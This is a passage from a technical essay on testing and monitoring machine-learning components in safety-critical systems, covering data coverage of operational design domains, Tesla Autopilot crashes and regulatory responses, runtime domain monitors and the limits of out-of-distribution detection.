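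A vision model is more like the train software in this respect, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to it. One remedy is to use bins only for the parameters that suit them. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) covers combinations of the discrete parameters, then searches the continuous ones for values that make the vehicle fail. Another remedy is to test each combination several times. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) recommends this for systems that don't always respond in the same way, and repeated testing also makes sense for a model whose result depends on which coat a pedestrian is wearing.

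Teams can also measure the pairwise coverage of tests they already have. In *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues did this for 7,489 tests of a NASA spacecraft and found that the tests missed only about 6% of pairs. A set of open-source tests for internet encryption settings covered less than half the pairs and almost no triples.

### A trial on aircraft collision avoidance

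Stefani and colleagues set a much stricter criterion, under which at least one scenario must fall in every cell that remains after removals. They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. Its domain has five variables:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
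| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 cells. The researchers reduced the previous advice to one bin because it does not describe the encounter's geometry. They also reduced the intruder's vertical speed to one bin because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios. That left 192,000 cells.

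They then applied two constraints. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft cannot get dangerously close in the time left. With τ as the time to closest approach in minutes, the largest relative altitude that still matters is

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200τ) feet

An aircraft ten seconds from closest approach can therefore ignore an intruder more than about 633 ft above or below it. Beyond about 26 seconds, the whole altitude range is relevant. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the constraints removed 60.2% of the cells, leaving 76,416.

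The researchers' 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations reached only 2,001 of those cells, or 2.62%. Before the constraints were applied, the data had reached 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, so the constraints removed most of the cells the data had reached. The low score is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of the 74,415 empty cells is more useful than the score because engineers can turn those cells into new scenarios.

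Stefani and colleagues also propose narrower bins where a variable has more effect on safety. They did not try this in the case study, where each variable's bins are all the same width.

The trial falls far short of its own target of 100%, so it does not meet EASA's requirement for complete data. Filling every empty cell would still not be enough, because the 76,416 cells contain only level intruders, while the listed domain includes intruders that climb or descend. The previous advice is also an input to the system and can change the advice it gives for the same encounter. All nine values of that input share a single bin, which cannot show whether each has been tested.

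The second constraint is also questionable because it removes cells where tests could reveal dangerous advice. Aircraft that are moving apart are in little danger if the system works, but a faulty network might advise a pilot who is safely descending below an intruder to climb. Stefani and colleagues say the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, which is true of the encounters only if the system's advice does not create danger.

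The method is still clearly better than inspecting the data visually, because it identifies what is missing. It also shows that full cell coverage is much stricter than the pairwise coverage EASA asks for when developers evaluate a model's performance. The original bins form 55 million cells but only 19,280 pairs. EASA does not specify how complete the data must be, and its rules are unfinished. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, and the agency had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

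### Coverage is not reliability

A cell counts as covered once one scenario falls in it, even if the system fails that scenario. Passing a test in every cell is better evidence, but it does not show how often the system will fail in operation.

Suppose the requirement is that the shuttle fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian in its path. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below a given value, a team needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5% at that value:

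n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p = 1/10,000, that is 29,956 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test plan allows one failure. If the limit were one in ten million, the team would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The calculation holds only if the tests are independent and the team draws them at random from the encounters that occur in operation. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of video, in which the shuttle might repeatedly meet the same four pedestrians. The system must also stay the same, since a retrained model may fail where the old one did not.

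Testing the shuttle once in each of its 62,464 cells takes more than twice as many tests as the 29,956 drawn as in operation, but it does not show that the failure rate is below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Suppose 10% of encounters fall in a single cell, where the shuttle fails once in 100 encounters, and that it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The shuttle would still have a 99% chance of passing all 62,464 tests, because only one of them is in the cell where it can fail. In the 29,956 tests drawn as in operation, it would fail about 30 times.

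Random tests, like randomly sampled training images, can miss rare conditions. If the shuttle always fails in a cell that comes up once in a million encounters, 29,956 random tests have a 3% chance of including that cell. A test in every cell would find the failure. The shuttle could still meet its limit of 1 in 10,000 with such a fault, but the manufacturer would want to know about it before it hurt someone. A team therefore needs tests chosen for coverage to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate how often they occur.

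### Weighting by exposure or severity

Plain cell coverage treats a common condition and a very rare one as equally important. A team can instead give each cell a weight and divide the total weight of the covered cells by the total weight of all cells. The choice of weight can change the result completely, as in this invented example with four cells:

| Cell | Share of driving time | Relative harm of a failure | Tested? |
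|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street, low speed | 60% | 1 | yes |
| Empty street, high speed | 30% | 5 | yes |
| Pedestrians, low speed | 8% | 20 | yes |
| Pedestrians, high speed | 2% | 100 | no |

Coverage is 75% by number of cells, 98% by driving time, 21% by harm, and 65% by driving time multiplied by harm. A team that reports only the 98% does not show that the most dangerous cell is uncovered. Weighting by harm alone can lead the team to spend most of its budget on situations that hardly ever occur. Driving time multiplied by harm is usually the best basis for deciding what to test next, although the harm figures are estimates and the driving times for rare cells are often not much more reliable.

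To weight by exposure, a team has to know how often each condition occurs. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommend real data if there are any, then simulations, then assumptions based on physics, and finally expert knowledge. They then compare the intended distribution P of each parameter with the distribution Q in the data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

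D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the bins, and D is 0 when the distributions match. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, 0.15 to 0.30 as moderate and 0.50 or more as a failure. They chose this measure because the chi-squared test, which EASA suggests, is unsuitable for large data sets, as its statistic grows in proportion to the amount of data. If rain should make up 20% of the data but makes up 20.1%, a set of 10,000 images passes easily but a set of two million fails, although the mismatch is trivial in both.

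The suggested thresholds can be too lenient for safety. After the shuttle moved to the wetter town, rain made up 20% of operation but only 2% of the data. That gives D = 0.298, which counts as moderate, yet the model missed three and a half times as many pedestrians. The method can also overlook empty bins, because it assigns them a probability of one in a million to keep D finite. If a condition makes up 0.1% of operation and is missing from the data entirely, D is about 0.006 and the match counts as excellent. This is a good reason to check completeness too, as Stefani and colleagues do in a second step. They also compare parameters one at a time, so the right amounts of rain and darkness would both pass even if every rainy image came from daytime.

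### Cells filled by simulation

Simulation makes rare cells much easier to fill, but the quality of the tests depends on the simulator. A simulator for VerticalCAS mainly has to reproduce the positions and speeds of two aircraft, while one for the shuttle's cameras has to reproduce whatever affects the model, which may include headlights reflected in a wet road or drops of water on the lens. If it draws falling rain over a dry road, the team can record full coverage of wet nights without ever testing the model on a wet road at night.

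*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) builds a domain from several attributes, turns each combination into a written prompt, and has an image generator produce test pictures. Testers can then look for errors in combinations that hardly appear in any collection of photographs. But if the generator ignores part of a prompt, the picture again counts towards the wrong combination, so someone has to check the pictures against the prompts.

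A team can check a simulator by running the same tests in simulation and on a real track for a sample of cells. Suppose the shuttle misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000 on simulated wet nights and 20 in 1,000 on the track. The failures in simulation may still be worth investigating, but the passes are weak evidence. The team should report real and simulated coverage separately. Synthetic data are most useful where real data are hard to collect, and EASA gives the example of conditions at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope.

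### When a high score is misleading

A full coverage score may only mean that the bins are wide. If "rain" is a single bin, a few drives in drizzle cover it. With two bins for each of the eight attributes, the shuttle's domain would have 256 cells, and 5,000 tests could fill them all. With four bins each, the same tests could reach at most 7.6% of the 65,536 cells. The team can check for this quickly by splitting each bin in half and counting again. A coverage figure means little unless the team publishes the bins with it.

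Near-duplicates can make a cell look better tested than it is. Ten minutes of video from one wet night contain 18,000 frames, but perhaps only a dozen pedestrians on a single street. In the VerticalCAS data, 1.97 million rows fell into 6,455 cells, an average of about 305 rows per cell. Counting separate drives, places and people gives a better idea of a cell's contents than counting frames or rows. Even then, a team under pressure to raise its score may fill each cell with the easiest example, such as a pedestrian in a reflective jacket under a street lamp.

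The most serious problem is choosing attributes that do not predict the model's errors. Suppose the shuttle's model misses 0.2% of pedestrians when the sun is high and 4% when it is low, and that the sun is low in a fifth of the images at every level of rainfall. The error rate is then about 1% in every rain bin. A team that divided its data only by rainfall could cover every bin and find the same acceptable error rate in each, without discovering that the model misses 4% of pedestrians when the sun is low.

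Engineers can look for this by comparing the conditions in failed tests with those in passed ones. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes measures of this general type, which compare how often each combination occurs in two classes of data. If failures are spread evenly over the bins but cluster in some other way, such as by street or time of year, the list of attributes is probably missing one. Sometimes no attribute that people can name will separate the failed tests from the passed ones, because inputs that are close together in the domain can be far apart in the model's internal representation. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover that representation and recommend measuring it separately.

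## Preventing use outside the domain

A system that passes every test inside its domain can still be unsafe if someone switches it on outside that domain. Manufacturers can tell users where the system works or build it so that it will not start anywhere else. A company that runs its own fleet can control where and when each vehicle sets off, and a regulator can restrict use through permit conditions.

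| Means | Conditions it suits | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the user | any that a manual can describe | the driver, on every trip |
| Map-based limit | fixed ones, such as road type | nobody, if the driver cannot override it |
| Activation lock | any that the vehicle can check at the start | nobody, if the driver cannot override it |
| Dispatch control | forecast weather, running hours, planned roadworks | the operator's staff, unless software assigns the trips |
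| Permit conditions | any that an inspector could verify | the company |

An activation lock keeps a system off until the conditions for its use are met. The lock often takes the road type from a map, but software can also use a map to apply a weaker restriction, such as a lower top speed. A permit does not stop a vehicle by itself, so if the example shuttle's permit ruled out night running, its operator would still have to program a lock or instruct dispatchers not to send it out after dark.

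Even a good combination of a lock and a dispatcher lets through some trips that will leave the domain. Suppose the shuttle makes 1,000 trips, and the rain exceeds 5 mm/h at some point in 20 of them. In eight of the 20, it is already raining too hard at the depot, so a lock stops them. Adding a dispatcher who has a forecast might raise the number stopped to 15, but would also cancel 30 trips that would have stayed within the limit. The other five trips would leave the domain while the shuttle is on the road.

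A privately owned car has no dispatcher, so its manufacturer has to choose between instructions and locks.

### Williston: a limit in the manual

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. On 7 May 2016, a Model S with Autopilot engaged was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify crossing traffic, and neither the car nor its driver braked.

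In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads". On a limited-access road, traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The road at Williston, US-27A, has four lanes and a central median, but other roads cross it. Tesla's software enforced several limits, none of which kept Autopilot off such a road:

| Situation | Software's response in 2016 |
|---|---|
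| Seat belt not fastened | Autopilot would not start |
| No lane markings detected | Autosteer unavailable |
| Speed limit unknown | 45 mph maximum, unless the driver pressed the accelerator |
| Road with no central divider | at most 5 mph above the speed limit |
| US-27A, with a divider and cross traffic | up to 90 mph |
| Hands off the wheel | a series of warnings, then a stop in the lane |

The car could already identify the type of road from satellite positioning, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs. Tesla used this information to set the maximum speed, but not to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. The software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, apparently because it had a median, but a median does not stop trucks from crossing at junctions. A lock that allowed Autopilot only on preferred roads would therefore have left it available at the crash site. To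 exclude roads with crossing traffic, the lock would have had to check for limited access.

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

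Board member Christopher Hart wrote in an added statement that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it or experiment to see how far the car can go. He also found the manual's wording ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway.

The Board recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards limiting each level 2 system to the conditions they had designed it for. It asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to develop a way to verify that they had. Tesla had changed its software in September 2016 to give earlier warnings. But a driver going faster than 45 mph on a preferred road with no vehicle ahead could still keep both hands off the wheel for two minutes before the first warning, or about 2.5 miles at 74 mph. Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

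### Delray Beach and Tesla's reply

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the trailer again sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The car was travelling at 69 mph, and neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports about 34 intersections and private driveways along that five-mile stretch of highway.

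Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, listed limits that Tesla had given drivers in his testimony to the US Senate, *Highly Automated Vehicles*. These limits allowed use on roads with a central divider, no cross traffic and clear lane markings, and ruled out city streets, sharp bends and bad weather with poor visibility. The road in the Delray Beach crash was outside these limits. Five manufacturers had answered the Board's recommendation by describing the steps they were taking. Tesla had replied, during the Board's investigation of another crash, that domain limits do not apply to level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

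The NTSB replied in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) that Tesla's position was contrary to J3016, which treats the domain of a level 2 feature as limited. This is correct, so Tesla was wrong that no limits apply. But J3016 also leaves the driver to keep the feature within its domain, as Tesla argued, and does not require the manufacturer to block use outside it.

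The case for a lock depends more on how drivers behave. Tesla's argument relies on drivers knowing the system's limits and watching the road. People are poor at monitoring a machine that usually works, as the NTSB noted in 2017, and research suggests that many drivers do not fully understand what their systems can do. A driver can sometimes judge better than a lock, for example by seeing that a newly opened motorway is suitable before it appears on the map. But refusing to start on a suitable road only inconveniences the driver, while starting on an unsuitable one can be fatal. The difference in harm is smaller when a lock switches off a system already in use, because an inattentive driver may not be ready to steer.

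NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would use its enforcement powers if it found a defect. The NTSB named that inaction as a contributing cause of the Delray Beach crash and objected that NHTSA was waiting for problems to occur. By February 2021, the NTSB had rated the other manufacturers' responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable. That October, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not responded to the recommendations, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

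### The investigation and the recall

NHTSA had by then begun to use its enforcement powers. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into 11 incidents in which Teslas with Autosteer engaged had encountered stationary emergency vehicles, and it later widened the work to 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

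| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was low, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that placed few limits on where and how people used it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) compares Tesla with other manufacturers of level 2 systems and calls it an "industry outlier" for this combination. Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. One of the fatal crashes, which closely resembled the one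 in Williston, happened in July 2023, when a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck that was turning across its path.

NHTSA grouped the crashes by how they happened, so its totals do not show how many would have been prevented by a lock that limited Autopilot to certain types of road. Such a lock would have prevented Autopilot's use at Warrenton, but it could have done little about most of the 145 low-grip crashes if they happened on permitted motorways. For those, Tesla would have needed a lock that responded to rain or a wet surface. An attention check could have helped in some crashes on any kind of road. The Board had recommended both locks and attention checks, which address different failures.

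In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars by sending them new software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says that the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall to resolve the investigation. It also says that Autosteer was designed for controlled-access highways, except when used with a separate feature for city streets. Tesla was thus stating a domain for a level 2 feature, a few years after telling the Board that such limits did not apply.

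The new software still let drivers use Autosteer outside that domain. It added checks on the driver when Autosteer was in use outside controlled-access highways, made the warnings more prominent, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, pairs the problem "Autopilot can be engaged off-highway" with a remedy of stricter attention requirements on the approach to traffic controls such as signals. Keeping Autosteer within its domain therefore still depended on the driver.

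On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a query into whether the recall was adequate. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the query covers use "in environments the system is not designed for" as well as misuse and confusion about which functions are on. NHTSA already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, across all three groups. Its preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered had found no difference in when the warnings began. One of the recall's changes, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on and off, was optional on cars already sold, and drivers could reverse it while driving.

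The 20 crashes show that the problem had not disappeared, but not whether it had become less common. Determining that would require a crash rate per mile, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without the new software. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had the update by January 2026, but this figure measures only installation.

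### The Key Largo verdict

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A road with a stop sign is outside the limits Tesla gave drivers for using Autopilot, but the system was available there.

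In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible, although the company had long argued that responsibility lies with the driver. The award against Tesla was about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage by the US site Electrek.

In July 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

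### Drive Pilot: a lock on activation

Mercedes-Benz prevents drivers from switching on Drive Pilot, a level 3 feature that lets them look away from the road, until all its operating conditions are met. The car compares its position with a detailed map and checks the other conditions with its sensors. The permit that California issued in June 2023 allowed Drive Pilot on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. It excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. In Germany, the maximum speed was at first 60 km/h and later 95 km/h.

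This only partly answers Tesla, because a level 3 system has to keep to its own domain anyway. General Motors' Super Cruise is a closer comparison. It is a level 2 system that launched in 2017 locked to mapped, limited-access highways, and it showed that a manufacturer could lock a driver-assistance system to its domain while leaving the driver responsible for supervising it.

A strict lock also limits how much customers can use the system. In California, Drive Pilot was useful mainly in slow daytime traffic on a few highways. Mercedes-Benz left it out of the January 2026 update to the S-Class, according to German press reports, which cited modest demand and high costs. The company turned instead to a level 2 system that works on more roads but needs the driver's constant supervision.

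## Detecting during operation that the domain has been left

A lock or a dispatcher cannot stop a trip that begins in drizzle and runs into a downpour, so the vehicle needs a domain monitor that checks conditions as it drives. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks as its example, splits the safety argument into three claims: that the system classifies each attribute correctly, that it works out from the results when it has left its domain, and that it carries out the response. The third claim needs its own evidence, since a Waymo car has detected floodwater and still driven into it.

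### How a domain monitor works

The example shuttle's monitor might repeat these steps every second:

1. Read the source assigned to each attribute.
2. Estimate the attribute's value and how wrong the estimate could be.
3. Evaluate the domain, which gives true, false or unknown.
4. Forecast whether any condition will soon fail.
5. Raise, keep or clear the alarm.

The designers choose the sources in advance. For the shuttle, they might be:

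| Attribute | Source | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped street, posted limit | satellite position and map | the map is out of date |
| Own speed | wheel sensors | wheels slip on a wet road |
| Rain | gauge on the roof, weather radar | radar averages over a wide area |
| Visibility | lidar | dirt on the sensor looks like fog |
| Standing water | camera, depth gauges at known dips | a camera sees the surface but not the depth |
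| Light | light sensor, list of broken street lamps | the list is incomplete |
| Construction zone | town's list of roadworks, camera, remote staff | repair crews start without notice |
| Road temperature | infrared thermometer | it measures only the patch below the shuttle |

The monitor calculates the remaining condition, the lower speed limit for rain after dark, from three of these attributes. It should also check that each source is working within its own operating conditions. Torens, Schirmer and Durak note in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain* that sensors have such conditions, just as machine learning components do. The error estimate has to grow with the age of the data, so a ten-minute-old radar reading needs a wider margin than a fresh one.

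A straight-line forecast is often enough. Because of the gauge's error, the shuttle can confirm that it is within its rain limit only when the reading is 4.0 mm/h or lower. If the reading is 3.4 and rising by 0.2 a minute, it will reach 4.0 in three minutes. A shuttle that needs two minutes to reach a safe stopping place has one minute to spare. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a method for learning a monitor that uses a sequence of observations to predict an exit from the domain. With enough warning, a vehicle can slow down or switch off some functions before its performance becomes unsafe, as *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes. Some exits, such as one caused by a burst water main, come without warning.

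Rain that hovers around the limit can make the monitor repeatedly switch its alarm on and off, which engineers call chattering. The usual remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, the shuttle might raise the alarm when the reading rises above 4.0 mm/h and clear it only after five minutes below 3.0 mm/h. This keeps the shuttle parked longer than necessary, but it stops passengers from having to ride in a vehicle that stops and starts every minute.

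### Attributes that only a learned model can recognise

A thermometer can measure road temperature, but no simple instrument detects a construction zone. The shuttle has to recognise cones and barriers in camera images with a neural network, possibly the same one that detects pedestrians. If a low sun makes that network miss pedestrians, the network may also miss cones. The monitor would then fail to detect the construction zone while the shuttle was also failing to detect pedestrians.

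Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors from their method of deriving a domain from data because a learned detector would need its own operational design domain, which someone would also have to monitor. Designers can end this regress by using information that does not depend on the system's camera, such as a town's list of roadworks. If no such information is available, a second model with a different sensor and different training data is still better than using one network to check itself.

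### Flight tests with a detector of people

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tested a domain monitor in flight. Torens, Jünger and colleagues began the work with future air taxis in mind in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) and extended it in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025). Their air taxi uses a downward-facing camera and a neural network to look for people on the landing pad, and must not land if anyone is there.

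They gave the whole aircraft a wider domain than the network:

| Attribute | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The monitor checks these limits without using the camera. For instance, it calculates height by subtracting the ground elevation on a terrain map from the aircraft's satellite-derived altitude. It also compares the aircraft's position with virtual boundaries and reports whether the aircraft is inside, near the edge or outside. A separate monitor measures the brightness, colour saturation, contrast and number of edges in each image. A safety switch treats the network's output as trustworthy only when neither monitor detects a problem.

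In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over an airfield at Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. They kept the same waypoints but flew at heights from 10 to 80 m and at 5 or 15 m/s, and on two flights they tilted the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Over the whole sample, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images taken inside the domain, the figures were 96% and 87%.

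The limits clearly separated conditions in which the network worked well from those in which it did not. But the researchers chose some flights far outside the domain, which makes the contrast larger than it would be in normal service. Even inside the domain, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, too many for it to clear a landing by itself. Its output also can't be trusted below the 20 m floor, so a pilot or another system has to watch the pad during the last part of every landing.

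On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so its height, speed and camera angle were all within limits. Of the four image measurements, only the edge measurement revealed the blur. Its value was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the flights inside the domain. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the tests do not show whether an aircraft would have responded correctly.

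### Outside the domain, unfamiliar, or wrong

The tape shows why a check of the stated conditions is not enough. A monitor can address three separate questions, and for each there are cases where only that answer is yes:

| Question | Example where only this answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is the condition outside the domain? | the shuttle drives at 42 km/h on a clear day, and its model detects everyone |
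| Is the input unlike the training data? | a new camera gives slightly different colours, but the model copes |
| Is the model about to be wrong? | on an ordinary afternoon, the model misses a pedestrian behind a lamp post |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety depends on whether the model's prediction is wrong, and that researchers study unfamiliar inputs mainly as a substitute for that question. "Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. When Guérin's team brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, with no obvious point at which the images stopped resembling the training data. Wrong predictions are much easier to identify on a labelled test set, but there are no labels during operation, so a monitor still has to look for indirect signs of error. *Mechanistic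 Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes one such sign, the absence of the internal features the model is known to rely on.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one monitor for each question and tried them on a network that finds the runway in simulated landing images. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation. The familiarity monitor used the same kind of image measurements as the DLR team. The error monitor compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections. The last column below follows from their results on 2,212 images:

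| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Error | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, and together they catch about half the errors. But they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Results on the remaining images are therefore barely more reliable than before. The domain monitor did much worse than in the DLR flights, perhaps because these images were closer to the intended conditions. It also had no data on weather or light.

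With mild noise added to the images, the familiarity monitor rejected almost all of them, although the network was still right on 68%. A monitor that relies on the network's internal values can also fail when the network does. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the error monitor caught only 6% of those failures.

### Three kinds of out-of-distribution detector

Machine learning researchers have proposed many more elaborate ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A confidence-based detector uses the model's own output. A classifier gives each class k a score sₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

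pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The detector flags an input if the classifier's largest softmax probability is below a threshold. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and the threshold is 0.7. If one image has scores of 5, 1 and 0, its largest probability is 0.98. If a second has scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, its largest probability is 0.40. The detector would flag only the second image.

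A distance-based detector looks at the features, the list of numbers by which the network represents an image just before it calculates the scores. For each class, engineers record the average features μ and how the features vary together, Σ. The detector then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new image's features z to the nearest class:

d² = min over classes of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

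This measures distance relative to the normal spread. A value 6 units from a feature's average is unremarkable if the feature usually varies by 5 units, but suspicious if it usually varies by 1.

A density-based detector uses a separate model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, p(x), and flags inputs with low p(x).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these quantities measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence may only mean that an image fits two known classes. High confidence can also mislead, because a model trained to tell cars from trucks may be sure that a dog is a truck if the dog shares the features that separate the two. Distance fails when the network never learned the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes,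 cats and trucks and showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. The distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Density-based detection has a subtler problem, as one of their examples shows. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density-based detector allowed to flag 5% of familiar inputs flags values above 1.96 or below -1.96, and catches 52% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that flagged only values above 1.64 would have the same false alarm rate and catch 64%. But its designers would need to know which side the unfamiliar inputs lie on to choose that rule.

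Designers can add a class for "anything else" to a classifier and train it on examples. Li and colleagues found that this works when the unfamiliar inputs that come later resemble those examples. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble flagging hamsters and mice.

### Why no detector works for everything

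Detection also has a theoretical limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, defines such detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it as the data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. The paper proves that this is impossible in full generality.

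For example, suppose 1% of the shuttle's training images show fog. The best detector rejects fog in a town where the unfamiliar inputs are also mostly foggy, but accepts it in a town where they are all snowy. Because the training data are the same for both towns, the algorithm must produce the same detector for both, and that detector will be wrong in at least one.

Some of the impossibility results hold even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, in this case, detection is learnable with standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some settings, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.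 *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning called non-uniform learnability.

This rules out a general guarantee of detecting conditions nobody anticipated, which a team with an incomplete list of attributes would most want. A good detector for a specific condition, such as fog or a dirty lens, is still possible.

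### Recent benchmarks

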